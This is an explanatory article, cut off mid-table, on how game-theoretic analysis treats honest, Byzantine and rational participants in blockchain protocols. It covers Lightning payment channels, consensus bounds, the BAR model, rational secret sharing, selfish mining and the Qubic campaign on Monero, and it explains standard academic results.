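# Rational, honest and malicious participants in the game-theoretic analysis of blockchain protocols

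## What do honest, malicious and rational mean in a protocol analysis?

A blockchain protocol is a set of rules for keeping a shared record, usually of payments, on computers whose owners do not trust one another. Nobody can force the owners to follow the rules, so researchers have to assume something about how owners will behave in order to prove a protocol secure. Researchers have traditionally divided participants into honest ones, who always follow the rules, and malicious ones, who may do anything. Game-theoretic analysis adds rational participants, who follow or break the rules depending on which benefits them more.

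Rational participants matter in blockchain analysis because the people who run a blockchain earn fees and rewards for doing their part, and can sometimes earn more by doing something else. In *SoK*, a survey of game-theoretic tools for cryptocurrency security, Azouvi and Hicks (2019) note that researchers have found many attacks that work through incentives, which they attribute to inadequate models.

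### Blockchains, miners and validators

A transaction is a signed message that moves coins from one owner to another. A blockchain is a list of transactions in chronological order, grouped into blocks, and many computers (nodes) each keep a copy. Every block contains a hash of the block before it. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Anyone who alters an old transaction changes the hash of its block, which then no longer matches the hash stored in the next block.

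A signature proves that the owner of a coin agreed to a payment, but it does not stop her from signing the same coin over to two people. Banks prevent this double-spending by keeping the accounts. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* (2008) proposed a way to prevent it without a bank. Participants called miners compete to solve a computational puzzle, and the winner adds the next block, which includes the solution (the proof of work) for everyone to check. An attacker who wants to change the record has to redo the work.

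The winning miner collects a reward in new coins plus the fees that senders attach to their transactions. Transactions wait in a pool, called the mempool, until a miner picks them, and miners normally prefer those that pay most. Bitcoin's security depends on miners with a majority of the computing power following the protocol, "whether because they are honest or simply rational", as Azouvi and Hicks put it. They put the price of half of Bitcoin's computing power for one hour at about $670,000 in May 2019.

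Ethereum, another large blockchain, replaced mining with proof of stake in September 2022. Its validators deposit 32 ETH (Ethereum's currency) to be allowed to propose blocks and vote on them. Ethereum's documentation page *Proof-of-stake (PoS)* describes how a transaction is processed. The user signs it and offers a tip, and the nodes check it and put it in their mempools. Every 12 seconds the protocol picks one validator at random to build a block, and a committee of other validators votes on the result. A block becomes final once validators holding two-thirds of all staked ETH have backed it. A miner who misbehaves wastes electricity, but a validator who signs two conflicting blocks can lose the deposit, a penalty called slashing.

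### Payment channels

Bitcoin can process tens of transactions per second, while Visa can process up to 47,000, according to *Towards a Game-Theoretic Security Analysis of Off-Chain Protocols* (Rain, Avarikioti and colleagues, 2021). Payment channels avoid this limit. Two people put a joint deposit on the blockchain once, then pay each other by privately agreeing on new ways to divide it. Bitcoin's Lightning Network is the most widely used system of this kind.

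Suppose Alice contributes 6 coins and Bob 4. They draw up a funding transaction, which will put the 10 coins where only a transaction with both signatures can move them. Before publishing it, they sign commitment transactions that pay 6 coins back to Alice and 4 to Bob. They have to do it in this order because if the coins went in first, either of them could hold the other's money hostage by refusing to sign anything more. They then publish the funding transaction, which opens the channel.

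Alice and Bob hold slightly different versions of the commitment transaction. If Alice publishes hers, Bob can spend his 4 coins at once, but a timelock prevents Alice from spending her 6 until a set time has passed. If Bob publishes his, he has to wait instead.

Now Alice pays Bob 2 coins, and they sign new commitment transactions that give Alice 4 coins and Bob 6. Alice still has the old transaction, and publishing it could gain her 2 coins. So at every update, each party also gives the other a secret that cancels the previous version. If Alice publishes the old split anyway, she risks the 4 coins she owns for a possible gain of 2, because Bob has until the timelock expires to use her secret in a revocation transaction that takes her 6 coins and leaves him with all 10.

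This protection burdens Bob too. He has to watch the blockchain or pay somebody to watch it for him, and he alone pays the fee for the revocation transaction. The fee can exceed the amount at stake if that amount is small enough.

Rain and colleagues count two ways of closing a channel as honest. When Alice and Bob have finished, they can close it together by signing a transaction that pays out the latest split directly. Either of them can also close it alone by publishing the latest commitment transaction and waiting out the timelock. In Core Lightning, a program for running Lightning nodes, the other party's settings determine how long that wait is, as ZmnSCPxj explains in the manual page *lightning-close*.

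### Payments through an intermediary

Alice can also pay someone with whom she has no channel, as long as a path of channels connects them. Suppose she owes Carol 3 coins, and Bob, who has a channel with Carol, will forward the payment for a fee of 0.1 coins. Alice does not want to pay Bob first and trust him to pay Carol, and Bob does not want to pay Carol first and trust Alice to repay him.

Lightning solves this with hashed timelock contracts, or HTLCs. An HTLC pays the recipient for revealing a secret before a deadline, and otherwise returns the coins to the sender. The payment then goes as follows:

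1. Carol picks a random secret and sends Alice its hash.
2. Alice locks 3.1 coins in a contract with Bob. He can claim them within 80 blocks if he produces the secret that matches the hash.
3. Bob does not know the secret yet, but he locks 3 coins in a contract with Carol under the same hash, with a deadline of 40 blocks.
4. Carol reveals the secret to Bob and gets her 3 coins.
5. Bob shows the secret to Alice and gets 3.1 coins.

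Bob's deadline with Carol has to come before his deadline with Alice. Otherwise Carol could wait until Alice had taken her money back, then claim the 3 coins and leave Bob with a worthless secret. Forty blocks, a little under seven hours at Bitcoin's average of ten minutes per block, is a realistic figure. Bitcoin Optech (2020), a publication for Bitcoin developers, used it in an example where Bob could recover 1 BTC if he saw no secret by then.

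No rule can make Bob carry out his steps. He forgoes a fee of 0.1 if he drops out before locking his coins, and loses 3 coins if he drops out after Carol has collected. Rain and colleagues point out that Lightning relies on these incentives to guarantee that either every channel on the path changes or none does. The protocol's designers rely on Bob to want his money because the cryptography only enables him to collect it.

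### Honest and Byzantine parties

An honest party follows the protocol whether or not it profits from doing so. A Byzantine party may deviate in any way, even at a loss to itself. The name comes from a parable that the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published in 1982, about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan of attack although some of them are traitors. "Malicious" in a security proof usually means Byzantine, which doesn't require an intent to harm. For example, a computer that sends different answers to different people because its memory is corrupted is also Byzantine.

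Since a Byzantine party can do anything, a proof has to limit how many there are. The best-known limit concerns consensus, in which all honest parties must decide on the same value, and if they all started with the same value, they must decide on that one. How many Byzantine parties a group can withstand depends on the network. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) introduced a model between a network that always delivers messages on time and one with no time limits. In one version, messages may arrive late until some moment that nobody knows in advance, and from then on every message arrives within a known time. Roughgarden (2021), in *Foundations of Blockchains*, calls the model a "sweet spot" for internet-scale protocols, since outages and attacks happen on the internet but eventually end.

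In such a partially synchronous network, *n* parties can reach consensus if and only if fewer than *n*/3 of them are Byzantine. Roughgarden's intuition is that *f* Byzantine parties may never answer, so an honest party can wait for only *n* − *f* replies before it acts. But the missing replies may be from honest parties with slow connections, in which case all *f* Byzantine parties are among those who answered. The honest replies then outnumber the Byzantine ones only if *n* − 2*f* is greater than *f*, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*, which means that tolerating one Byzantine party requires at least four parties in total.

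*On the impossibility of Byzantine agreement for n=3f in partial synchrony* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2019) gives a fuller proof that shows how the traitor causes disagreement. It uses three parties, A, B and C. If C has crashed and the other two both start with the value 1, they must at some point stop waiting and decide on 1. If A has crashed and the other two start with 0, they must decide on 0. In the third case, nobody crashes, but B is Byzantine and the network delays all messages between A and C. A starts with 1 and C starts with 0. B tells A that it started with 1 and tells C that it started with 0. To A it looks as if C had crashed, so A decides on 1. To C it looks as if A had crashed, so C decides on 0. The two honest parties now permanently disagree. Replacing each party with a group of up to *f* parties extends the argument to any *n* up to 3*f*.

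Unforgeable signatures do not help here, because B signs both of its conflicting messages. Stronger assumptions allow more failures. Dwork and colleagues show that any minority of failures is tolerable if parties can only crash and never lie. If messages are signed and always arrive within a known time, consensus is possible with any number of Byzantine parties. Blockchain designers can seldom rely on either assumption. Roughgarden traces the "33%" in many proof-of-stake white papers to this theorem.

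The proof does not depend on why B lies. This makes the positive half of the theorem very strong, because it holds for any motive or none. But the guarantee does depend on how many parties lie. If lying were profitable and more than a third of the parties lied as a result, the guarantee would no longer apply.

### The Byzantine-Altruistic-Rational model

Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) faced this difficulty before blockchains existed, in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*. They wanted to build services out of machines that belong to many people, with no central authority. Their example was a backup service in which members of a group store copies of one another's files. The groups they had in mind were 30 co-workers with home computers, 500 students in a dormitory, and 50 non-profit organisations with refurbished PCs. Each member gains from having others keep her files but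 gains nothing directly from keeping theirs, so everyone has a reason to cheat a little.

The Byzantine model treats every such deviation as a fault and assumes a limit on the number of faults, which is not credible when all the members are tempted to deviate. A model with only selfish members can fail if one broken machine acts against its owner's interest. The BAR model therefore has three types of node. Altruistic nodes, which other papers call honest, follow the protocol even when they would gain by deviating. Rational nodes deviate if and only if it increases their net benefit, counting costs such as bandwidth and storage. Byzantine nodes deviate arbitrarily.

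Aiyer and colleagues also classify nodes as Byzantine if they pursue a goal the analyst has not specified, such as harming the system. Whether a node counts as rational or Byzantine therefore depends on how the analyst describes participants' goals. An attacker who spends money to ruin a competitor is rational in the everyday sense, but Byzantine in a model that counts only earnings inside the protocol.

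Combining malicious and rational participants in one model makes proofs harder, because a theorem about both has to handle the complications of each. As Azouvi and Hicks explain, security researchers usually give an adversary no particular payoff and limited computing power, while game theorists give their agents exact payoffs and usually put no limit on what they can compute.

### Games and Nash equilibrium

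Analysts work out what rational parties will do by modeling their situation as a game. A game consists of a set of parties, the strategies available to each, and a utility function. A strategy is a party's complete plan of action, and a strategy profile contains one strategy for every party. For each profile, the utility function assigns every party a number, usually the money it gains or loses.

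Rain and colleagues discuss a small game, taken from earlier work, in which Alice and Bob are closing a channel. Each chooses between closing together and closing alone. Each cell below lists Alice's utility first.

| | Bob: together | Bob: alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: together** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Alice: alone** | 0, 1 | ½, ½ |

One can read the numbers as a measure of convenience. Whoever closes alone has to wait for the timelock and gets 0, while the other gets 1. If both try to close alone, either may have to wait, so each gets ½.

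A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile from which no single party gains by changing only its own strategy. In symbols, a profile σ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every party *p* and every other strategy *s* that *p* could choose,

*u*ₚ(σ) ≥ *u*ₚ(σ with *s* in place of *p*'s strategy).

Closing together, the cooperative outcome, is the only Nash equilibrium in the table. If Alice alone switches, her utility falls from 1 to 0, and the same goes for Bob. Closing separately is not an equilibrium, because either party could go from ½ to 1 by switching. In the two remaining cells, the party with 0 could get 1 by switching.

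The original game also allows a party to do nothing, which adds two equilibria. In each, one party closes the channel alone and the other ignores it. A game can have several Nash equilibria, and the definition provides no way to choose among them. It also doesn't cover two parties changing their strategies together. The simplified game leaves out the main thing a channel has to guard against, which is a party publishing an old split. For protocols in which people act in turn and see what others have done, analysts use a tree instead of a table.

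### What the backup system tolerated

Aiyer and colleagues used Nash equilibrium as the test for their backup system, BAR-B. They assumed that rational nodes follow the protocol if it is a Nash equilibrium, even when deviating would be equally good. They also assumed that users gain much more from the service than they give up for it, and that rational nodes are cautious, so each one expects the maximum number of Byzantine nodes, all acting to hurt it. At most (*n* − 2)/3 of the *n* nodes may be Byzantine. All the others may be rational, so the system needs no altruistic nodes.

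That limit is slightly stricter than the classical one, since tolerating *f* Byzantine nodes takes at least 3*f* + 2 nodes in total instead of 3*f* + 1. The extra node is needed because of a conflict of interest. Nodes take turns proposing commands to a shared log. When a proposer is slow, the others want to close its turn with a default value and move on, but the proposer would rather make everyone wait until its own command goes through. The designers therefore barred the proposer from helping to close its own turn, and they needed one more node to replace it in that step.

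They handled other temptations similarly. After a timeout, a node has to pass on either the command it received or a notice that none arrived. The notice is as long as the longest possible command, because a short one would save bandwidth and so reward lying. If a node fails to send an expected message, the recipient stops dealing with it. If the Byzantine nodes also stop dealing with it, it may be unable to collect enough replies the next time it wants to propose something, and a cautious node will not take that risk. If a node signs a receipt for a file and later returns the wrong data, the two signed messages prove its guilt, and the other nodes expel it.

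The prototype backed up 100 MB of data to 10 nodes in under four minutes, and the owner could recover the data after 3 nodes failed. Its shared log handled about 15 requests per second. One round of agreement took up to 60 milliseconds with 5 nodes, while a well-known protocol that guards only against Byzantine faults took 15 milliseconds on weaker hardware. Aiyer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the digital signatures their design requires.

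These measurements concern speed, and most of the runs included no failures. The claim that selfish users will follow the protocol rests on a proof. For each message in the log protocol, Aiyer and colleagues checked whether a node could gain by withholding it, altering it or sending it at another time. They also checked whether a node could gain by sending extra messages. They found no deviation that would benefit a node acting alone.

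Two of the assumptions behind that proof fit a closed group, such as a dormitory, better than a public blockchain. The first is that a trusted authority decides who may join and gives each member a single identity, whereas anyone can start mining bitcoin. The second is that rational nodes do not collude. The model classes nodes that do as Byzantine, so a large enough group colluding for a common interest would exceed the limit on Byzantine nodes. Aiyer and colleagues left relaxing these assumptions about rational nodes to future work.

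## Why can a protocol that withstands malicious parties fail against rational ones?

A protocol that withstands Byzantine parties also withstands rational ones, provided there are few enough rational parties, because a Byzantine party can do anything that a rational party can do.

### How profit defeats a threshold

Suppose 100 validators run a consensus protocol that tolerates 33 Byzantine parties. The proof assumes that the other 67 follow the protocol even when doing so is unprofitable. If some deviation earns extra money for any validator who tries it, all 100 have a reason to deviate, and the guarantee no longer holds once more than 33 do. The validators don't need to conspire, because each responds to the same reward. Bitcoin miners face a similar shared incentive when somebody offers a fee to any miner who leaves out a certain transaction.

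Clement, Napper and colleagues (2006), in *BAR Games*, see no obvious way to limit how many selfish parties deviate when deviating only requires downloading a program from a website. They conclude that designers must allow for every party deviating. They also point out that protocols usually compensate for Byzantine parties' misbehaviour by giving everyone else extra work, which selfish parties are unlikely to volunteer for. A defence against Byzantine parties can therefore create a new reason to deviate.

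The argument shows only that the guarantee no longer applies. A deviation may be harmless even if everyone adopts it, so one has to examine each protocol to find out whether it fails.

### What a simulation proof leaves out

Cryptographers often prove payment protocols secure by comparing them with an ideal version in which a trusted party takes everyone's inputs, does the computation and returns the results. The real protocol counts as secure if nobody can tell the two versions apart, since an attacker then gains nothing significant from the absence of the trusted party. Azouvi and Hicks trace this method, called simulation, from its origins in secure computation to Canetti's Universal Composability framework, which extends it to protocols that run in combination with others.

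The ideal functionality describes what the trusted party does. Rain and colleagues point out that it has to allow everything participants can do in the real protocol, sensible or not, because otherwise the two versions would differ. If Bob can abandon a payment halfway in the real protocol, he must be able to abandon it in the ideal one. A successful proof then shows that participants can do only what the ideal functionality permits. The framework does not cover which of the permitted actions pays best, and protocol designers have answered that question with informal arguments.

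An attack can go unnoticed in a simulation proof if the protocol's model permits it. In the wormhole attack on Lightning, for example, two intermediaries take a fee that belongs to a third, and any faithful model of Lightning has to permit this. Even a proof that holds for any number of corrupt parties can leave open whether the honest ones would do better by cheating.

### Secret sharing with a known last round

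Secret sharing splits a secret among *n* parties so that any *m* of them can recover it. In Shamir's scheme, a dealer picks a polynomial of degree *m* − 1 whose value at zero is the secret, and gives each party its value at another point. If *m* is 2, the polynomial is a straight line. Two points determine the line, but one point reveals nothing about its value at zero. The scheme withstands up to *n* − *m* bad parties, because the remaining *m* will pool their shares.

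*Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) examines what happens if nobody is good in this sense. It assumes that each party primarily wants to learn the secret and secondarily wants as few others as possible to learn it. All parties are supposed to broadcast their shares simultaneously.

Suppose recovery takes three shares and Alice is deciding whether to send hers. If exactly two others send theirs, she can recover the secret without sending anything, while the two who sent are one share short. If fewer than two send, she cannot recover it whatever she does. If more than two send, everyone learns it anyway. Withholding never leaves Alice worse off and sometimes leaves her better off, so it weakly dominates sending. The others reason the same way, so no one sends a share.

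*Rational Secret Sharing Revisited* explains that when exactly the number of parties needed to recover the secret take part, everyone sending their share is not a Nash equilibrium. When more take part, it is one, because a single missing share makes no difference. Halpern and Teague therefore set a stricter test, calling a mechanism practical if its recommended strategy is a Nash equilibrium and also survives the repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies.

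Adding rounds does not help if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody sends a share in that round, because the others have no later round in which to respond. The round before it then becomes the last one that matters, so nobody sends a share there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Halpern and Teague prove that no practical mechanism with a fixed limit on its length lets anyone learn the secret.

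Their solution is to make the last round unpredictable. In a simple version for three parties who need all three shares, each party secretly tosses a coin every round and sends its share if the coin lands heads. The parties then reveal their coins. If someone tossed heads and sent nothing, the others stop for good. With fair coins, a cheat learns the secret alone with probability ¼, when both others also tossed heads, and loses it with probability ¾. Cheating does not pay if

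¼ · *u*(only I learn it) + ¾ · *u*(nobody learns it) < *u*(everyone learns it).

For parties whose utilities violate this inequality, the designer can make heads less likely.

This version fails when exactly two coins land heads, because the party who tossed tails receives the other two shares, can combine them with its own to learn the secret, and has no reason to continue. Halpern and Teague fix this by having the parties exchange scrambled bits, which tell each of them whether the number of heads is odd without revealing the individual coins. A party sends its share only if it tossed heads and the number is odd. If all three toss heads, everyone learns the secret. If only one does, it sends its share, which is not enough to reveal the secret, and the parties try again with new shares from the dealer. If two do, nobody sends anything. A party about to send now knows that the other two tossed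 either two heads or two tails. With fair coins, it could therefore withhold its share and still learn the secret half the time, so the coins may need a stronger bias towards tails.

The expected number of rounds is constant, but the method needs at least three parties. Halpern and Teague show that no practical mechanism exists for two parties who need both shares, however long it runs. Kol and Naor (2008) later observed that earlier cryptographic solutions all had an exponentially large upper limit on their running time. Because backward reasoning works from any known limit, even one that large, they found a scheme that has no upper limit.

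### A broadcast that everyone leaves to others

Secret sharing fails among rational parties because they want to keep others from learning the secret. Reliable broadcast can fail even though all the parties want it to succeed, because sending messages costs money.

A leader sends a value to a group, and all non-Byzantine parties must end up with the same value, even if the leader sends different values to different parties. The classic solution is the Dolev-Strong algorithm, which assumes signed messages that arrive on time. It runs for *f* + 1 rounds, where *f* is the maximum number of Byzantine parties. A party that receives a new value adds its signature and, in the next round, relays the message to everyone who has not yet signed it. At the end, a party that has seen exactly one value accepts that value, and otherwise declares the leader faulty.

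The number of rounds matters because a valid message in the last round carries *f* + 1 signatures, so at least one signer is not Byzantine and has already relayed the value to the rest. A Byzantine group therefore cannot introduce a new value to only some of the others in the last round.

*BAR Primer* (Clement, Li and colleagues, 2008) examines this algorithm and notes that nobody had yet documented rational behaviour breaking an existing Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol. It assumes that a party gains utility when the broadcast succeeds and loses some with each message it sends. It also assumes that rational parties are cautious, as in the backup system BAR-B, and that each expects the other non-Byzantine parties to follow the protocol.

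Such a party can save money by relaying a value to just enough parties that *f* + 1 others have it, instead of to everyone. At least one of those others is not Byzantine and will relay the value to the rest. The party gets the same benefit while sending fewer messages, so the algorithm is not a Nash equilibrium. In a group of 100 with *f* = 2 and an honest leader, the party relays the value to 2 others instead of 98.

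The lazy strategy is harmless if only one party adopts it, but suppose all the non-Byzantine parties do. Alice, Bob and Carol are rational, and Dave and Erin are Byzantine, so *f* = 2.

1. Alice is the leader and sends her value to three parties, Bob, Dave and Erin.
2. Bob needs to relay it to two more parties, and picks Dave and Erin.
3. Dave and Erin stay silent. At the end of round three, Carol has received nothing and declares Alice faulty, while Alice and Bob accept the value.

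The parties now disagree, although only two are Byzantine and neither has sent a false message. The Dolev-Strong proof assumes that Alice and Bob do work that each expected somebody else to do.

Clement, Li and colleagues prove that someone will want to deviate if everyone else obeys the protocol. They infer that all rational parties will become lazy, but the proof does not strictly show this, because a party who expected the others to be lazy might decide to relay more.

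Their repaired protocol, Just TRB, removes the savings with methods like those of BAR-B. Every party must send every other party exactly two messages per broadcast, using dummies if necessary, or lose contact with the recipient. The two messages take equal resources to send. A party who misses a leader's message must also send resource-intensive "penance" messages to everyone it still deals with, so that parties don't break off contact merely to save on messages. Clement, Li and colleagues prove that following Just TRB is a Nash equilibrium for cautious parties in an endless series of broadcasts. The series needs to be endless because losing contact is no punishment after a known last broadcast.

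### Selfish mining

Bitcoin's rules require a miner to publish each new block at once and to build on the longest chain. If two branches are equally long, the miner builds on the one it received first. When everyone complies, a miner with 30% of the computing power can expect 30% of the rewards. The conventional wisdom was that no minority could do better, until Eyal and Sirer (2013) described selfish mining in *Majority is not Enough*.

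A selfish pool (a group of miners who share their revenue) keeps a new block secret and starts work on the next one. If the other miners find a block first, the pool immediately publishes its own, which creates two branches of equal length. The pool builds on its own branch, the other miners split between the two, and the branch that gets the next block survives.

If the pool finds a second block before the others find one, it has a lead of two. It keeps mining in secret until the others come within one block, then publishes its whole branch. Everyone switches to the longer branch, and the blocks the others found in the meantime earn nothing. Both sides waste some work, but above a certain pool size the honest miners waste proportionally more.

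Let α be the pool's share of computing power, and γ the fraction of the other miners' power that builds on the pool's branch in a tie. The pool's share of the blocks in the final chain is

*R* = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)].

This exceeds α, the reward for honest mining, when

(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ) < α < ½.

If the pool loses every tie in which the others find the next block, γ is 0 and the threshold is one third. A pool with 40% of the power then gets about 48% of the blocks, while a pool with 30% gets about 27% and would do better to mine honestly. The threshold falls to a quarter if γ is ½, and to zero if γ is 1. Eyal and Sirer argued that a pool could bring γ close to 1 by filling the network with non-mining nodes that spread the pool's blocks quickly.

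A larger share of the blocks does not immediately earn the attacker more money, because withholding blocks slows the whole chain down. The systematic review *Examining Attacks on Consensus and Incentive Systems in Proof-of-Work Blockchains* (2024) notes that the attacker gains nothing until the protocol responds by making the puzzles easier.

Selfish mining starts while most of the computing power is still honest, as Bitcoin's security argument requires. Once a selfish pool is above the threshold size, each member earns more as the pool grows, so outsiders want to join and members want to admit them. Eyal and Sirer expect rational miners to keep joining until the pool has a majority and controls the currency.

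Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners choose at random between equally long branches. This would set γ, the share of honest miners who build on the selfish pool's branch in a tie, to ½, and the threshold for profitable selfish mining to a quarter of the mining power. *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* (Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar, 2015) then computed the best possible strategies. The improvement over the original strategy was fairly small, but it was enough for some pools below a quarter to profit despite the proposed fix. In a model where blocks take time to travel, the threshold disappears, and even a small miner can gain by deviating occasionally.

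Selfish mining can become profitable for smaller miners when fees vary from block to block, according to both *Bitcoin under Volatile Block Rewards* (2024) and an earlier model, WeRLman. But WeRLman underestimated how large a miner must be to profit, because its simulated miner could predict when the next unusually high fee would arrive.

Changing the rewards is another possible remedy. *Better Incentives for Proof-of-Work* (Sliwinski and Wattenhofer, 2022) proposes a blockchain in which a block can refer to several earlier blocks, so that no block is discarded because of a fork. Each block loses a small part of its reward for every block it competes with, and blocks withheld for too long earn nothing. The paper proves that a deviating group reduces its own rewards, provided it has a minority of the computing power and no outside motive.

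### When rational adversaries are easier to handle

In *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010) appear to claim the opposite. They expect game-theoretic models to make protocol design easier, since "rational behavior may be easier to handle than malicious behavior".

Both claims can be true because they concern different participants. Suppose a protocol has 33 Byzantine parties and 67 honest ones. If the 33 become rational, they will no longer attack at a loss, so every protocol that was secure remains secure, and protocols that were impossible before may become possible. If the 67 become rational instead, the security proof can no longer rely on them to be honest. Gradwohl and colleagues themselves say that one advantage of the rational model is that it does not assume some parties are honest.

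Assuming that parties are rational can make a problem easier or harder to solve. A protocol is fair when one party learns the result of a computation if and only if the other does. Azouvi and Hicks describe a weaker, game-theoretic definition of fairness by Asharov and colleagues, which protocols can meet in some settings where the usual one is impossible. Some consensus protocols can also tolerate more deviating validators if those validators are rational. Secret sharing, however, is easy with enough honest parties but impossible in a fixed number of rounds when everyone is rational.

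The advantage of facing rational adversaries also depends on knowing what they want. A fine of 10 coins deters a party who would gain 5 from cheating, but not one whom a competitor has secretly promised 20 to cheat.

### Do most parties stay honest anyway?

One can object that this is too pessimistic, since most people run the standard software unmodified and many want the system to succeed. Bitcoin's early history gives the objection some support. Eyal and Sirer reported in 2013 that some mining pools had more than a quarter of the computing power, and at times more than a third, yet as far as they knew all pools had followed the protocol. Two years later, Sapirshtein and colleagues wrote that nobody had observed selfish mining in Bitcoin.

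This record is weaker evidence of altruism than it looks. Sapirshtein and colleagues attribute it partly to the original strategy requiring a large, well-connected miner, a requirement that would have kept purely selfish miners honest too. Eyal and Sirer add that a selfish pool could easily hide its behavior, for example by publishing its blocks from many addresses.

The objection has better support from theory, because a protocol may not need many honest parties. *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority* (Ong, Parkes and colleagues, 2007) gives a simple method for recovering a shared secret that works with many rational parties and a small honest minority. The rational parties have no incentive to deviate, even in groups.

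To keep a selfish mining pool below one third of the computing power, miners with more than two thirds of it would have to refuse to join, however much the pool paid. Eyal and Sirer doubt that so many miners are altruistic, because anyone can mine and people do it for money. Sliwinski and Wattenhofer accept that most miners may stay honest while the stakes are low, but the stakes change over time.

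Financial incentives can also weaken existing honesty. Azouvi and Hicks cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which a nursery began fining parents who collected their children late. Parents treated the fine as a price for extra childcare and came even later, and they did not return to their old habits when the nursery abolished the fine.

In the clearest recent case of miners abandoning the rules, Qubic, a blockchain network with its own token, ran a campaign against the cryptocurrency Monero in 2025. Qubic advertised it as a "51% takeover" and said it used the proceeds to support its token and pay bonuses to miners. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) attributed blocks to Qubic by combining network data with keys that Qubic later disclosed. Qubic's share averaged 23.38%, and it never had a majority over a whole day.

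Lee and Kim identified ten periods of likely selfish mining, in which Qubic's share averaged 28.33% and γ was close to 0. At that γ, selfish mining is in theory profitable only with a share above one third, so Qubic should have lost money. Over these periods and the intervals after them, when mining was easier, Qubic earned 11,045 blocks, 4.0% fewer than honest mining would have yielded.

The episode supports the theory's prediction about who can profit, but it is evidence against the idea that software defaults and goodwill keep large pools honest. In a model that counts only Monero rewards, Qubic was Byzantine because it deviated at a loss. Lee and Kim suggest that it may have wanted publicity or hoped to gain from damaging confidence in Monero. If it hoped for such a gain, it was largely disappointed, as Monero's price fell by 1.0% between 1 August and 17 October, while the price of Qubic's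 own token fell by 43.2%.

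## How is a payment protocol written as a game?

Whether Qubic was rational depends on which gains the analyst counts. The analyst has to settle such questions before proving anything about rational parties, and does so by writing the protocol as a game. This means choosing the players, listing everything they can do, deciding who moves when, marking the intended course of play, and assigning each player a utility for every possible outcome. Rain and colleagues did this for the closing of a Lightning channel.

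### Why one simultaneous move is not enough

In the older model of channel closing, which fits in a small table, Alice and Bob each choose once, at the same time. Such a game cannot represent Lightning's punishment, because Bob can use a revocation transaction only after Alice has cheated, and here he would have to decide whether to punish her before knowing whether she had.

The older model's payoffs also stay the same whatever the channel contains. But whether Bob gains by punishing Alice depends on her balance and the fee.

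Rain and colleagues work with the game tree itself. Every finite game tree has an equivalent table of conditional plans, such as Bob's plan to "punish Alice if she publishes an old split". But the table doesn't show the order of moves, and Rain and colleagues give a small example in which an analyst who uses it would overlook a rational course of play.

### Extensive form games

An extensive form game is a game drawn as a tree. Each branching point belongs to one player, the branches are the actions available to that player, and each endpoint lists everyone's utility. Formally, the game consists of four things, (*N*, *H*, *P*, *u*):

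- *N* is a finite set of players.
- *H* is the set of histories, which are the sequences of actions that can occur. It includes the empty history ∅, where the game starts. If it includes a sequence, it also includes every shorter sequence with which that one begins. A history is terminal if no action can follow it.
- *P* is the next-player function, which names the player who moves after each non-terminal history.
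- *u* is the utility function, which gives every player a utility for each terminal history.

Suppose Alice can publish either the latest split or an old one, and Bob can respond to an old one by punishing her or ignoring it. The histories are then ∅, (latest), (old), (old, punish) and (old, ignore). *P*(∅) is Alice and *P*(old) is Bob. The other three histories are terminal, so *u* gives each player a utility for each of those histories.

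A player's strategy assigns an action to every history after which that player has to move. Bob's strategy must therefore include a response to an old split even if Alice never publishes one. The model represents deterrence this way because Alice's best choice depends on what Bob would do if she published an old split.

### Players, actions and turns in the closing game

The closing game has two players, Alice and Bob. Miners are not players, because the model assumes that they behave honestly and that every revocation transaction succeeds. The latest split gives Alice *a* coins and Bob *b*, both greater than zero. In the channel where Alice started with 6 coins and then paid Bob 2, *a* is 4 and *b* is 6.

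Alice moves first and has four ways to begin closing the channel:

- publish the latest split alone;
- publish an old split alone, which gives her *d* coins more than she deserves;
- propose the fair split for both to sign;
- propose a split that gives her *c* coins too much.

If she publishes the latest split, the game ends. If she publishes an old one, Bob can ignore it or publish the revocation transaction, for which he pays a fee *f*.

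If Alice proposes a split, fair or unfair, Bob has more options. He can sign it, ignore it, or close the channel alone with the latest split. He can also publish an old split that favours him, and Alice can then punish him or ignore it. Or he can propose another payment within the channel, in either direction. If Bob ignores Alice's proposal, she moves again. She can close the channel alone, honestly or dishonestly, propose a payment herself, or do nothing and leave the money locked in the channel.

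Payments still matter at this late stage because Alice's signed proposal remains open. Suppose she proposes to take 5 coins when she deserves 4. If the two then agree that Bob will pay her 1 coin, her proposal becomes the fair split, and Bob can still sign it.

Real users can act whenever they like, but a game tree needs a fixed order of moves. Rain and colleagues give Alice the first chance to start closing. If she does nothing, Bob can start the same game with the roles swapped. If he also does nothing, the money stays locked.

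The next step is to mark the honest histories. Alice's game has two. She either closes alone with the latest split, or proposes the fair split and Bob signs. Rain and colleagues mark histories instead of complete strategies because a protocol's intended behaviour is a single path through the tree. Many strategies follow that path and differ only in what the players would do after a deviation.

### Utilities in the closing game

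Each player's utility is the money they receive minus the money they are owed under the latest split. If Alice owns 4 coins and leaves with 4, her utility is 0. A negative utility means she has lost money. Utility excludes the fee for an ordinary closing transaction, because the parties set it aside when they opened the channel.

Three small quantities represent considerations other than the division of the money:

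- α is the benefit of closing the channel, which frees the coins for other uses.
- ε is the cost of waiting for one's coins after closing alone.
- ρ is each party's profit from an update, on the assumption that a fair trade lies behind the payment.

All three are positive but infinitesimal, meaning smaller than any positive amount of money. A player therefore compares two outcomes by money first and considers these quantities only if the money is equal.

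Rain and colleagues also assume that ρ < ε < α. The benefit of closing the channel (α) exceeds the cost of waiting (ε) because access to one's coins is useful even after a delay. The benefit of updating (ρ) is smaller than the cost of waiting because parties who have started to close a channel presumably expect little from another payment.

In a doctoral dissertation that includes the closing game, Rain (2025), in *Automated Security Analysis of Blockchain Protocols*, draws the tree with the utilities at its endpoints. They include the following:

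| Course of play | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice publishes the latest split | α − ε | α |
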